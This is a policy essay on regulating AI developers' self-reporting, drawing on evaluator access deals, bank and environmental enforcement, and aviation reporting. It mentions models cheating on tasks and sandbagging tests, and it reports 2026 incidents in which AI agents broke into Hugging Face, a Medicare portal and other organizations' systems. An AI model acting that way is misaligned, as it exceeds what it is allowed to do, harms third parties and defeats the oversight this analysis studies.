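Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, says that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR* says the team has six people. OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with four organizations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects many of the agreements' terms.

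| Evaluator | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Almost everything staff on risk assessment can see | No user data, legal information or details of model architecture; redactions in categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to; what employees tell them needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
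| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected internal tests | No published results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | Mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers |

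OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. No evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The access also lasts only six weeks or four months, whereas GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous access, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

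Still, some of the terms are useful. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it refused, so readers can treat a refusal as possible bad news. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic, by contrast, is paying Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already has a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has objected to evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. Even an unpaid evaluator may want the company to invite it back, and Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027.

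Most of what outsiders have published since September comes from arrangements that began before the promises. The most important example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR had the right to say so. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the evidence could help rivals go faster.

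METR also checked one of Anthropic's own conclusions in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A regulator could act on such a disagreement without deciding that anyone had lied, but it may not be able to see the evidence. For example, Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not to a public authority. A regulator that wants to rely on embedded evaluators therefore needs its own right to read their full reports.

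### Reports from employees

Hiding a danger usually requires several employees to keep quiet. If 20 people know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in any round, there is an 18% chance per round that at least one of them will. Adding the running example's 10% audit raises the chance of exposure to 26%, which is high enough for a fine of 50 to deter lying. But if fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance of reporting to 0.2%, the chance of exposure falls to 14%, which is too low for the same fine to work.

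California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports of serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. The statute doesn't list private evaluators among these recipients, and this gap matters more now that evaluators depend on talking to staff.

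OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A legislature could reduce the problem by protecting good-faith disclosures to approved evaluators and requiring those evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential.

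### When the numbers disagree

A developer's report can differ enormously from a regulator's own test even if the developer is honest. METR, for example, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours, when runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, to more than 270 hours, when they counted as successes. Two honest testers could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of almost 25.

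A developer's results and a regulator's can also differ by chance. If a model does something alarming in 1% of runs, and a developer and a regulator each do 100 runs, there is a 46% chance that only one of them sees it.

Two estimates can differ without contradicting each other. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company had written about six weeks earlier that the speedup was at least 1.5 times. METR's margin of error ran from about 1.3 to 3 times, so the two statements are compatible.

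Test results may also be a poor guide to a model's behavior in real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results hold outside the particular settings tested. A model may also perform worse on a test than it could, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats as a concern.

Before accusing a developer, a regulator should repeat the developer's test with the same version of the model, tools, instructions and scoring. If the gap between their results disappears, it was probably caused by a difference in method. If it remains after enough runs, the regulator has good reason to demand the complete logs. Setting the scoring rules before either side sees a result can prevent many disputes.

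### What developers learn from being checked

Repeated checks also reveal information about the regulator. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2026) studies a rule-maker who repeatedly uses the same rule, which depends on a fact only the rule-maker knows. In the paper's example, a seller knows whether demand is high or low. A buyer values the product at either 0.5 or 1. The higher value is twice as likely as the lower one when demand is high and half as likely when demand is low.

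If they trade only once, the seller can give the product away when demand is low and charge 1.5 when it is high. The buyer must agree before learning the price, and accepts because it breaks even on average. The seller earns 0.75. If they trade repeatedly, the buyer learns the demand from the first round's price and never buys again if that price is 1.5. The seller's best lasting policy is then to price as if the buyer already knew the demand, charging 0.5 when it is low and 1 when it is high, which earns only about 0.58 a round.

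Doval and Smolin prove more generally that a seller with a single buyer can do no better than reveal some or all of what it knows and then use a rule that doesn't depend on what it keeps private. Their results assume an extremely patient buyer and a seller that can commit to its rule.

An AI regulator could hide how good its tests are. Suppose the tests catch either 40% of lies or none, with equal probability, and developers don't know which. Developers then expect a 20% chance of detection, which is just enough to keep them honest, and the regulator's loss is 2. If the regulator keeps using the same tests, developers may eventually find out how good they are, perhaps from its enforcement record or by leaving out something small to see whether it notices. They will then lie whenever the tests are useless. The regulator's loss is still 2 if the tests work but 6 if they don't, so its average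 loss rises to 4. If the regulator instead makes a fresh choice of tests each round, with a 20% chance of detection every time, it can announce that figure, because knowing it doesn't help a liar.

Bank supervisors have argued for years over how much to reveal about the models they use in stress tests. These models estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, and the supervisor may require more capital as a result. Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams analyzed the choice in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). If the supervisor publishes its model, banks can choose investments that look safe in the model but are risky in reality. If it keeps the model secret, banks may avoid socially beneficial investments for fear of failing the test. The supervisor can reduce that fear by making a secret test easier to pass, but some disclosure can still be best, for example when banks have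 a strong appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital does little damage.

In October 2025, the US Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress-test models and inviting comments on them, which Michael Barr, one of its governors, opposed. An AI regulator could reasonably publish which dangers it tests for and what result would lead to a restriction, while keeping the test questions secret and replacing them often. A developer could then plan its products without being able to train its model on the answers.

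### How banks report their own risk

Bank supervisors have long set requirements for banks based on the banks' own reports of their risk. Since the 1990s, international rules agreed in Basel have let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Each bank estimates a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A lower estimate reduces the capital the bank needs, so every bank has a reason to underestimate.

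Supervisors check the estimate by *back-testing*, which means comparing it with what happened. They count the days on which the bank lost more than its estimate, called *exceptions*, over 250 trading days, or about a year. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. Under the rules adopted in 1996, the bank's capital requirement for trading was broadly its average estimate times a multiplier that rose with the number of exceptions:

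| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 3.40 |
| 6 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 |

Newer Basel rules use multipliers between 1.5 and 2, but keep the same bands.

The number of exceptions is only a rough guide to a model's accuracy. If exceptions are independent, a bank with an accurate model still has five or more in about 11% of years. Suppose another bank sets its estimate 12% too low and its daily results follow a bell curve. Its losses will exceed the estimate on about 2% of days, or five times a year on average. In any given year, it has a 44% chance of having four or fewer exceptions and avoiding a penalty. Even with the higher multiplier in other years, it needs about 4% less capital on average than an honest bank.

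The highest multiplier is only a third above the lowest, so a bank that understates its risk by more than a quarter still profits if the multiplier is the only penalty. After ten exceptions, however, supervisors presume the model is faulty and can order the bank to improve it or stop using it, which is a stronger deterrent.

In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng tested whether large banks deliberately under-reported their risk. They compared each bank's number of exceptions with its equity, or shareholders' capital, in the previous quarter. Banks had substantially more exceptions after their equity fell, which suggests that they understated their risk when capital was scarce. Turbulent markets could have caused both changes, so the researchers ran a second test using a point in the Basel rules where the benefit of under-reporting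 changes abruptly, and it supported the same conclusion. Under-reporting was worst when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most needed accurate reports.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, used data on individual loans in Germany. From 2007, German banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against loans. They moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the banks' models with loans under the older, simpler rules. In a 2016 version of the paper, they reported that the models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual rates. Banks that gained more from under-reporting did more of it. They also charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safer, which suggests they knew the true risk.

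These studies concern banks, and AI developers could behave differently. Back-testing also needs frequent results, such as a bank's daily profit or loss, so it would suit only some parts of AI safety. For example, if a developer says its monitoring misses at most 1% of rule-breaking by agents, a regulator could plant 250 harmless violations and count the misses. The regulator could use the same statistics as for banks and tighten its restrictions as the misses increased. But passing this test would be weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a rare attack unlike any of the planted violations.

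### Warning signs in AI reports

Results that cluster just below a threshold are suspicious. Auditors paid by Gujarat's factories reported many readings slightly under the legal limit. If nobody is manipulating the results, a score very close to a threshold should be about as likely to fall above it as below, so the chance of ten such independent scores all falling below is about 1 in 1,000. A developer that honestly keeps improving its safeguards until its model passes produces the same pattern, but the history of test runs can distinguish this from manipulation. When a developer changes a threshold, as Anthropic did for the automation of AI research in its August report, the regulator should also check results against the old one.

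Forecasts that keep missing in the same direction are another sign of false reporting. A regulator could ask each developer to predict its next model's results, then compare the predictions with the outcomes. If honest errors were equally likely in both directions, five underestimates of danger in a row would happen about 3% of the time. But honest forecasters can share a blind spot. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected AI to speed up Anthropic's research substantially. One-sided errors are therefore stronger evidence of false reporting if they grow when the developer has more to gain, as they did at the German banks.

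A regulator should also notice when a developer's reports never change. If each new model had a 20% chance of being dangerous, independent of the others, a developer would have only about a 1% chance of building 20 safe ones in a row. Doval and Smolin show that a rule-maker who keeps track of past reports can punish a developer when the frequencies of its reports don't fit what the rule-maker knows. A developer could get around this by reporting the expected number of dangerous models but naming the wrong ones, so the regulator still has to test some models. Identical wording from quarter to quarter is a weaker sign of false reporting, but the regulator should ask about it if the company has retrained its models in the meantime.

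Comparing a developer's reports with the incidents outsiders discover can show how much the developer leaves out. Suppose outsiders discover eight incidents, and the developer had already reported six. If those eight are typical, the developer reports about three-quarters of its incidents, so if it has reported 30, there were probably about 40. This estimate is likely to be too favorable for incidents that stay inside the company, because outsiders rarely find those. A developer may also fail to report an incident because of poor monitoring rather than dishonesty.

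A regulator could compare a developer's reports with its private behavior, as with the interest rates that German banks charged. For example, a developer might tell the regulator that a model is low-risk but withhold it from most of its own staff, or warn its insurer of dangers that it left out of its filings. Such discrepancies can have innocent explanations, like protecting trade secrets, but the regulator can ask the developer for them.

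None of these signs is strong enough to justify a fine. In the audit example at the start of this section, half of the developers that showed the warning sign were honest. The regulator should use such signs to decide what to investigate, and punish only the violations it finds.

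## Rewarding self-reporting and keeping a record of it

Audits find only some violations, so a regulator gains when developers report the others themselves. The regulator can encourage this by penalizing self-reported violations less and by treating developers with a good record more leniently in later rounds. American environmental and aviation regulators have combined these incentives for decades, but California's SB 53 includes neither.

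### A lower penalty for coming forward

Lower penalties sound like a concession that must weaken deterrence. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that they need not. In their model, an authority examines a share of people at random and fines those who have done something harmful. Someone who has done it will report it if:

penalty for reporting ≤ audit probability × fine

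In the running example, the audit probability is 0.1 and the fine is 50, so the penalty for reporting can be as high as 5. Half-strict treatment imposes exactly that penalty on a developer, so it was the strictest treatment the regulator could impose in a single round.

Suppose a company that builds a dangerous model can report it and pay a penalty of 5, instead of facing a one-in-ten chance of paying 50. The expected penalty is the same, so the option to report doesn't change the company's decision about building the model. Under either rule, it builds the model if it is worth 7 to the company, but not if it is worth 4. If the regulator cut the penalty for reporting to 2, the company would build the model even if it were worth only 4. The discount should therefore be just large enough to get the company to report.

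Self-reporting saves the regulator money because it doesn't have to audit developers that have already confessed. Suppose there are 100 developers, 20 of them dangerous, and the regulator audits a tenth of them each round. Without self-reporting, that takes 10 audits. If the dangerous developers come forward, the regulator can audit a tenth of the remaining 80, which takes eight audits and deters just as well. Companies that dislike risk also benefit from knowing what they will pay.

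A developer might confess to something small to draw attention away from something worse. Kaplow and Shavell deal with this by varying the audits. Those who report nothing face the most audits, those who admit to lesser violations face fewer, and those who admit to the worst face none. For each report, the rule is:

audit probability = (highest penalty for reporting − penalty for this report) ÷ (fine − penalty for this report)

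If the penalty is 5 for reporting a dangerous capability and 2 for reporting a lesser violation, the regulator should audit 10% of developers that report nothing and 6.25% of those that report only the lesser violation. A developer with a dangerous capability that reported only the lesser violation would pay 2 and face a 6.25% chance of paying 48 more. Its expected penalty would be 5, the same as if it had reported the dangerous capability.

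Kaplow and Shavell caution that the advantage of self-reporting depends on how the authority finds violators, and can disappear. One such case is an incident that is already in the news. If the regulator has an 80% chance of tracing it to the right developer anyway, that developer will confess for any penalty up to 40. A large discount would then reward the developer for information the regulator would probably have obtained anyway, so the discount should depend on how likely the regulator was to find out.

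Regulators can also offer rewards other than leniency. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that only developers that contribute information about risks and safeguards should receive what other developers contribute. This reward doesn't require the regulator to relax any restriction. But a developer could qualify with trivial contributions unless someone checked them. The information is also worth little to a company that believes it is ahead of its rivals.

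### Earning a way back

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority deals with each person once. A regulator that deals with the same companies repeatedly can also base their later treatment on the violations it has caught. Winston Harrington modeled this in 1988 to explain a puzzle in American environmental enforcement. According to *Regulatory dealing*, companies complied much of the time even though the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it observed and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying.

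Harrington's regulator divides companies into two groups. Those in good standing face few inspections and small fines, while the others face frequent inspections and large fines. If an inspector catches a company in good standing breaking the rules, the regulator moves it to the harsher group. The company can return only if an inspector later finds it complying, and then only with some probability.

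Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this scheme with the following numbers.

| | Good standing | Harsher group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine | 10 | 150 |

Suppose complying costs 200 a round. In a single round, even a company in the harsher group would rather risk the expected fine of 150. But if a clean inspection gives it a 90% chance of returning to good standing, complying until it returns costs about 877 in today's money, including what it expects to pay afterward. Never complying and staying in the harsher group costs 1,500. The company therefore complies to get better treatment, even though the expected fine alone is too small to make it comply. If the chance of returning is only 10%, complying costs about 1,737, so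 the company doesn't comply.

The same company breaks the rules whenever it is in good standing, because the expected fine is then only 10. Harrington's scheme therefore gets companies on probation to comply by letting them break the rules once they return to good standing. That may be tolerable for small pollution leaks, but it would be a serious flaw for dangerous AI models, because the developers in good standing would be the ones taking the risk.

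Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students at Purdue University make 61 choices each. In the version just described, the students complied 63% of the time in the harsher group and 11% of the time in good standing, where theory predicts 100% and 0%. They violated the rules more when complying cost more and less when they had a better chance of returning to good standing, but their behavior changed less sharply than theory predicts. A regulator shouldn't expect a small change in the terms to switch a company from lying to telling the truth.

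Evidence from real companies is limited but consistent with the theory. Cason and Gangadharan cite a 1998 study by Eric Helland of American pulp and paper mills, which found that regulators inspected mills more often for three to six months after catching a violation. A 2004 study by Heather Eckert of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly. Another explanation of the puzzle is *regulatory dealing*, in which the agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objects that Harrington's result may not hold unless all companies are identical and the regulator knows their compliance costs. An AI regulator doesn't know how much a restriction would cost each developer or how patient each one is.

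### Ending leniency after a lie

A record is more useful in the running example because the regulator uses it against liars and doesn't have to tolerate dangerous models from developers in good standing. Suppose the danger lasts, each round has a new report and an independent audit of each claim of safety, and developers believe the regulator's promises. A developer that admits the danger gets a share *x* of strict treatment, which lowers its payoff by 10*x* a round, or 100*x* over all rounds.

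First suppose that the regulator keeps no record. A developer that the audit catches lying pays the fine and then gets the same terms as one that confessed. If *L* is the expected cost of lying until caught:

*L* = 0.1 × (50 + 0.9 × 100*x*) + 0.9 × 0.9 × *L*

*L* = (5 + 9*x*) ÷ 0.19

The developer tells the truth if 100*x* is no more than *L*:

19*x* ≤ 5 + 9*x*, so *x* ≤ 0.5

This is the same limit as in a single round. Now suppose that a caught lie ends leniency for good. The liar then faces full strict treatment from the next round on, and *L* is 14 ÷ 0.19, or about 73.7, as in the earlier calculation for renewed reports. Honesty is now the better choice if:

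100*x* ≤ 14 ÷ 0.19, so *x* ≤ 14/19 ≈ 0.74

The regulator's expected loss is 6 − 4*x* a round, so it falls from 4 to 6 − 4 × 14/19 ≈ 3.05. This improvement requires no extra audits and no higher fine. In theory it doesn't require punishing anyone either, because no dangerous developer lies.

The threat is also easy to believe, because the regulator would choose full strictness anyway once an audit had exposed a dangerous developer. But the regulator's promise to be only three-quarters strict with a developer that has confessed remains hard to believe.

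Leniency doesn't have to end permanently. If the regulator restores it after *n* rounds, the limit is:

*x* ≤ (14 − 9*d*) ÷ (19 − 9*d*), where *d* = 0.9^*n*

| Time without leniency after a caught lie | Highest *x* compatible with truth | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 12 rounds, about three years | 0.70 | 3.22 |
| 20 rounds, about five years | 0.72 | 3.12 |
| Permanent | 0.74 | 3.05 |

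A three-year ban achieves more than four-fifths of what a permanent ban does. A temporary ban also gives a developer under new management some reason to behave well, and it does less damage if the regulator has made a mistake.

### When a mistake counts as a lie

Regulators can mistake an honest error for a lie. Suppose this happens in one in ten audits of safe, honest developers. If each developer has a 0.1 probability of being audited in a round, 1% of these developers are wrongly accused each round. Under a permanent ban, about a third of them would be under strict treatment after ten years, and no one would benefit. Cason and Gangadharan make the same point about Joseph Greenberg's 1984 scheme, which puts repeat offenders in a third group that they can never leave. If inspectors sometimes accuse the innocent, every company eventually ends up in that group.

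Kaplow and Shavell conclude that if the discount for self-reporting works perfectly, every offender confesses, so anyone the authority punishes for a false report is innocent. Real offenders don't all confess, but the better the discount works, the more carefully a regulator should check that an apparent liar really lied.

Harsh treatment of mistakes also discourages developers from looking for them. Suppose a developer reports in good faith in March that its model is safe, and a search of its records in June could reveal that the report was wrong. If the regulator treats a correction like a lie it has caught, a developer that comes forward faces the fine of 50 and strict treatment from then on, and loses 150 in all. If it keeps quiet, it loses 73.7 on average. It would therefore hide what it found, and the search would only have turned an honest mistake into a deliberate lie, so a sensible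 developer doesn't search.

The regulator can treat the correction as an ordinary admission instead. At the limit of 14/19, though, an admission costs a dangerous developer exactly as much as silence, so even a cheap search isn't worth its cost. If a search costs 0.5 and has a 20% chance of revealing a danger, the developer will do it only if:

0.2 × (73.7 − 100*x*) ≥ 0.5, so *x* ≤ 0.71

This extra concession raises the regulator's loss only from 3.05 to 3.15. It works because a developer that never searched faces the same punishment as a liar if an audit finds the danger first. If the regulator excused ignorance and applied just the terms for an honest admission, a dangerous developer would lose less than half as much by not searching as by confessing, and most developers would prefer not to know.

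A regulator can avoid this problem by specifying the searches it expects and punishing developers that skip them. A developer that ran a required search and missed something would then keep its leniency, but one that skipped the search could not plead ignorance. The regulator can use computing records to check whether the search took place.

Requiring AI developers to keep their logs also lets a regulator check their past conduct, which pollution regulators often can't do because nobody can measure last year's emissions today. In a 1993 experiment by James Alm and colleagues, people paid tax more honestly when auditors who found a false return went back over earlier years than when they audited later years instead. People who expected later audits could cheat until the first audit and then behave well for a while.

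### The American environmental audit policy

Since 1995, the EPA has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it promptly and corrects it pays none of the punitive part of the fine. If it found the violation some other way but still reports and corrects it, it pays a quarter of that part. The agency can still take any money the company saved by breaking the rules, so that the violation isn't profitable. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and repeats of a violation at the same site within three years.

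The EPA has pointed to the number of disclosures as a sign of success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the self-reported violations with those found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Companies were more likely to disclose failures to file reports and less likely to disclose emissions violations. One explanation is that companies had too little to gain from admitting a large violation, even with a reduced penalty. Another is that internal checks are better at finding missing paperwork. The comparison can't show which is right because it leaves out the violations that nobody found.

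For an AI regulator, the obvious risk is that developers will regularly report late forms and minor bugs but very rarely report dangerous capabilities. The regulator could not detect this from the number of reports alone.

Self-reports may still be evidence of how well a company will comply. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that after companies disclosed violations and committed to regular checks, regulators moved their enforcement effort elsewhere. The companies' compliance and environmental performance also improved, which suggests that the lighter enforcement was justified. In a 2008 draft on facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, Toffel and Short found that those with clean past records had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution after self-reporting, and that regulators gave them what the two call an "inspection holiday". They found no evidence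 of improvement or lighter inspection at facilities with poor records.

A related 2010 study by the same two researchers used data from 1993 to 2003 to examine which facilities kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to do so if they were under heavy surveillance or had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment, and less likely if they had a history of poor compliance. The reports therefore seem most informative when they come from companies the regulator already has some reason to trust, and inspections help to make self-reporting work.

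This evidence doesn't show that reporting made companies cleaner, because companies chose whether to report. For example, a new manager determined to clean up a plant might have disclosed its old violations and cut its pollution at the same time. A regulator could still use the disclosure to predict how the plant would behave, but couldn't expect the same improvement from pushing reluctant plants to disclose.

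Guerrero and Innes avoid part of this problem by comparing state laws. Some American states passed statutes that kept companies' internal audits out of court or gave companies immunity for violations they disclosed, while others didn't. Using data on industries in each state from 1989 to 2003, Guerrero and Innes found that limited protection tended to reduce both pollution and government enforcement activity. More sweeping immunity had the opposite effect, because it weakened companies' reasons to prevent pollution. Theory predicts this result when the penalty for reporting falls too far below the expected fine. However, states may have chosen their laws for reasons connected with pollution.

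Better evidence exists on the effect of a bad record. The EPA kept a monthly watch list of facilities under the Clean Air Act. The list was for internal use until late 2011, when its existence and the names on some editions became public. *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (2016) uses this as a natural experiment to try to separate the effect of being listed from that of publicity. A first listing cut the average probability of a violation by 10 to 15 percentage points. This suggests that companies respond when a regulator starts to watch them more closely, though the study concerns violations that inspectors could detect and provides little evidence about what companies kept hidden.

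### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In 1974 a United Airlines crew came dangerously close to the ground while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, and the airline warned its own pilots about the approach. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

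NASA removes the names before it shares anything. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still put a finding on the pilot's record, but it waives the fine or suspension provided that:

- the pilot filed the report within ten days;
- the violation was inadvertent;
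- it involved no accident or crime;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

The pilot therefore gets limited immunity that depends on a record, and the five-year condition resembles the temporary bans in the running example. NASA also acts as a go-between, which a regulator that cannot commit to its future policy might need. The FAA can learn, for example, that pilots keep misreading a particular chart without learning which pilots.

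NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. This volume shows that confidential reporting can work on a large scale, but not how much safer it has made flying. Since 1976, aircraft have also gained better warning systems and airlines have improved their training, and no comparable country made the same changes without a reporting program. NASA warns that the reports can't be used to measure how often something happens, because people choose whether to file them. A rise in reports about a runway could mean that the runway has become more dangerous or that pilots have started talking about it.

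There is some evidence that fear of detection drives the reports, as in Kaplow and Shavell's condition. In a 1987 study, Michal Tamuz found that voluntary reporting increased after the FAA installed software that automatically detected aircraft flying too close together. Immunity became more valuable once the agency was likely to find out anyway. The study also suggests that mistakes software can't detect are more likely to stay hidden, because pilots have less reason to report them.

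AI developers differ from pilots in ways that make this approach hard to copy. With only a handful of developers, reports can't be kept anonymous as they can among hundreds of thousands of pilots. A developer may also profit from the dangerous model it reports, whereas a pilot who misread a chart usually has no financial interest in doing so again. Aviation's immunity spares the pilot a penalty, but the FAA can still ground an aircraft that a report shows is unsafe. An AI regulator could similarly waive the fine for a reported violation and keep its power to restrict the model, but developers usually fear the restriction more than the fine.

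### The AI incidents of 2026

Several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems in 2026. No regulator had told them beforehand what they would gain by coming forward, so the episodes show how officials behaved without a published discount for self-reporting, but not how well one would work.

| Incident | Known timeline | Who made it public or told officials first | Official response |
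|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | Break-in on 18 June; OpenAI discovers it on 11 August and gives notice 30 days later | OpenAI, by email to a public inbox | Questions from a parliamentary inquiry |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Attack from 11 to 13 July; OpenAI identifies its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July | EU investigation; US Senate inquiry; lawsuit by California |
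| Anthropic models breach three organizations in tests | Earliest breach in April; disclosure on 30 July | Anthropic | Industry-wide inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies in an outside laboratory's test | Public confirmation after nearly two months | Google, when a newspaper asked | Industry-wide inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission |

OpenAI deserves some credit for the Australian notice, because officials might never have discovered the break-in without it. But if the company had written to the right office the day after it discovered the break-in, the inquiry would have had much less to ask about. Under most discount schemes, waiting a month would have disqualified OpenAI from leniency, even though its notice gave the Australian government new information.

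Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. By then, officials and journalists knew about the attack but not who was responsible. OpenAI's admission was therefore useful, but less useful than a report of an attack nobody had noticed.

Anthropic disclosed its breaches without waiting for a victim or a reporter to expose them. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the breaches happened during badly configured evaluations, and that a malicious software package published by one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic made the disclosure ten days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The timing is consistent with the theory that one company's bad news makes it harder for the others to stay silent, but also with Anthropic honestly searching for incidents of its own because of that attack. Reuters reported that Anthropic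 disclosed a fourth incident in September, as one would expect if it had kept looking.

California's lawsuit and the EU investigation concern OpenAI, not Anthropic, which disclosed its own breaches. This is weak evidence that disclosure protected Anthropic. The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents and a well-known victim, so officials might have pursued OpenAI first whatever anyone had disclosed. Google is not a target of either action, although it spoke publicly only when a newspaper asked.

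The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry doesn't separate candid companies from quiet ones either. Reuters reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed an inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it can't have been started to punish that disclosure. How the Commission uses companies' answers could still affect how much they volunteer next time.

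After Anthropic reported on the visa applications, the White House demanded immediate disclosure from all developers. The demand probably burdened Anthropic much less than its rivals, and it may have looked like a reward for having already reported. A rival that would have preferred to stay silent could reasonably have been annoyed.

The outcomes since October make the comparison less favorable to disclosure. California's November lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's own figures. A lawyer advising a developer on an undiscovered breach could cite it as an example of what can go wrong after a disclosure, but could not cite any written rule setting out what the company would gain.

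A useful public record would note when each incident happened, when the company discovered it, when the company reported it, who found it first and how officials responded. It should include more than a count of incidents, because a developer that searches carefully and reports 30 problems may be safer than one that reports three, and ranking developers by number would penalize careful searching. The record should also list late discovery and late reporting separately because they need different remedies. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare incident, which is a reason for better monitoring, and another 30 days to report it, which is a reason for a firmer duty to report.

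Even with a good record, researchers would need time to learn whether officials reward candor. Suppose officials penalized 30% of companies that came forward and 60% of those that didn't. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 40 self-reported incidents and 40 that companies didn't report. They would also have to account for differences in severity.

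## Using rival developers and other audiences

A regulator that oversees several developers can learn about one of them from what the others report. If two companies train similar models in similar ways, a danger found in one model is more likely to be present in the other. The regulator can then rely less on a developer's own report when deciding how to treat it, which gives the developer less reason to hide things. Customers and investors also read what a developer publishes, and their reactions can strengthen or weaken its incentive to be honest.

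### Comparing developers

In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed regulating monopolies that have little reason to cut their costs by comparing them with other firms. The price each firm receives depends on the costs of identical firms. Suppose a hospital spends $8,000 on an operation that it could do for $7,000. The hospital gains nothing by saving the $1,000 if the government reimburses its actual costs, but it keeps the full $1,000 if the government pays the average cost at other hospitals. In Shleifer's model, every firm then cuts its costs to the efficient level. The method also works for firms that differ, if the regulator can observe the differences. Shleifer notes that the American Medicare program pays hospitals in a very similar way, using groups of related diagnoses.

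In the running example, suppose that two developers' models are always either both dangerous or both safe, and that the regulator treats each developer according to the other's report. Admitting danger then doesn't hurt a developer, because its report affects only how the regulator treats its rival, while a lie still risks a fine. Both developers tell the truth without the regulator having to promise leniency, and its expected loss is 2 per developer, the same as with full information.

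Real models are less alike. Let *r* be the probability that one developer's model is dangerous if the other's is. The regulator now restricts some safe models and misses some dangerous ones, and its expected loss per developer is:

0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × (1 − *r*) × 30 = 8 − 6*r*

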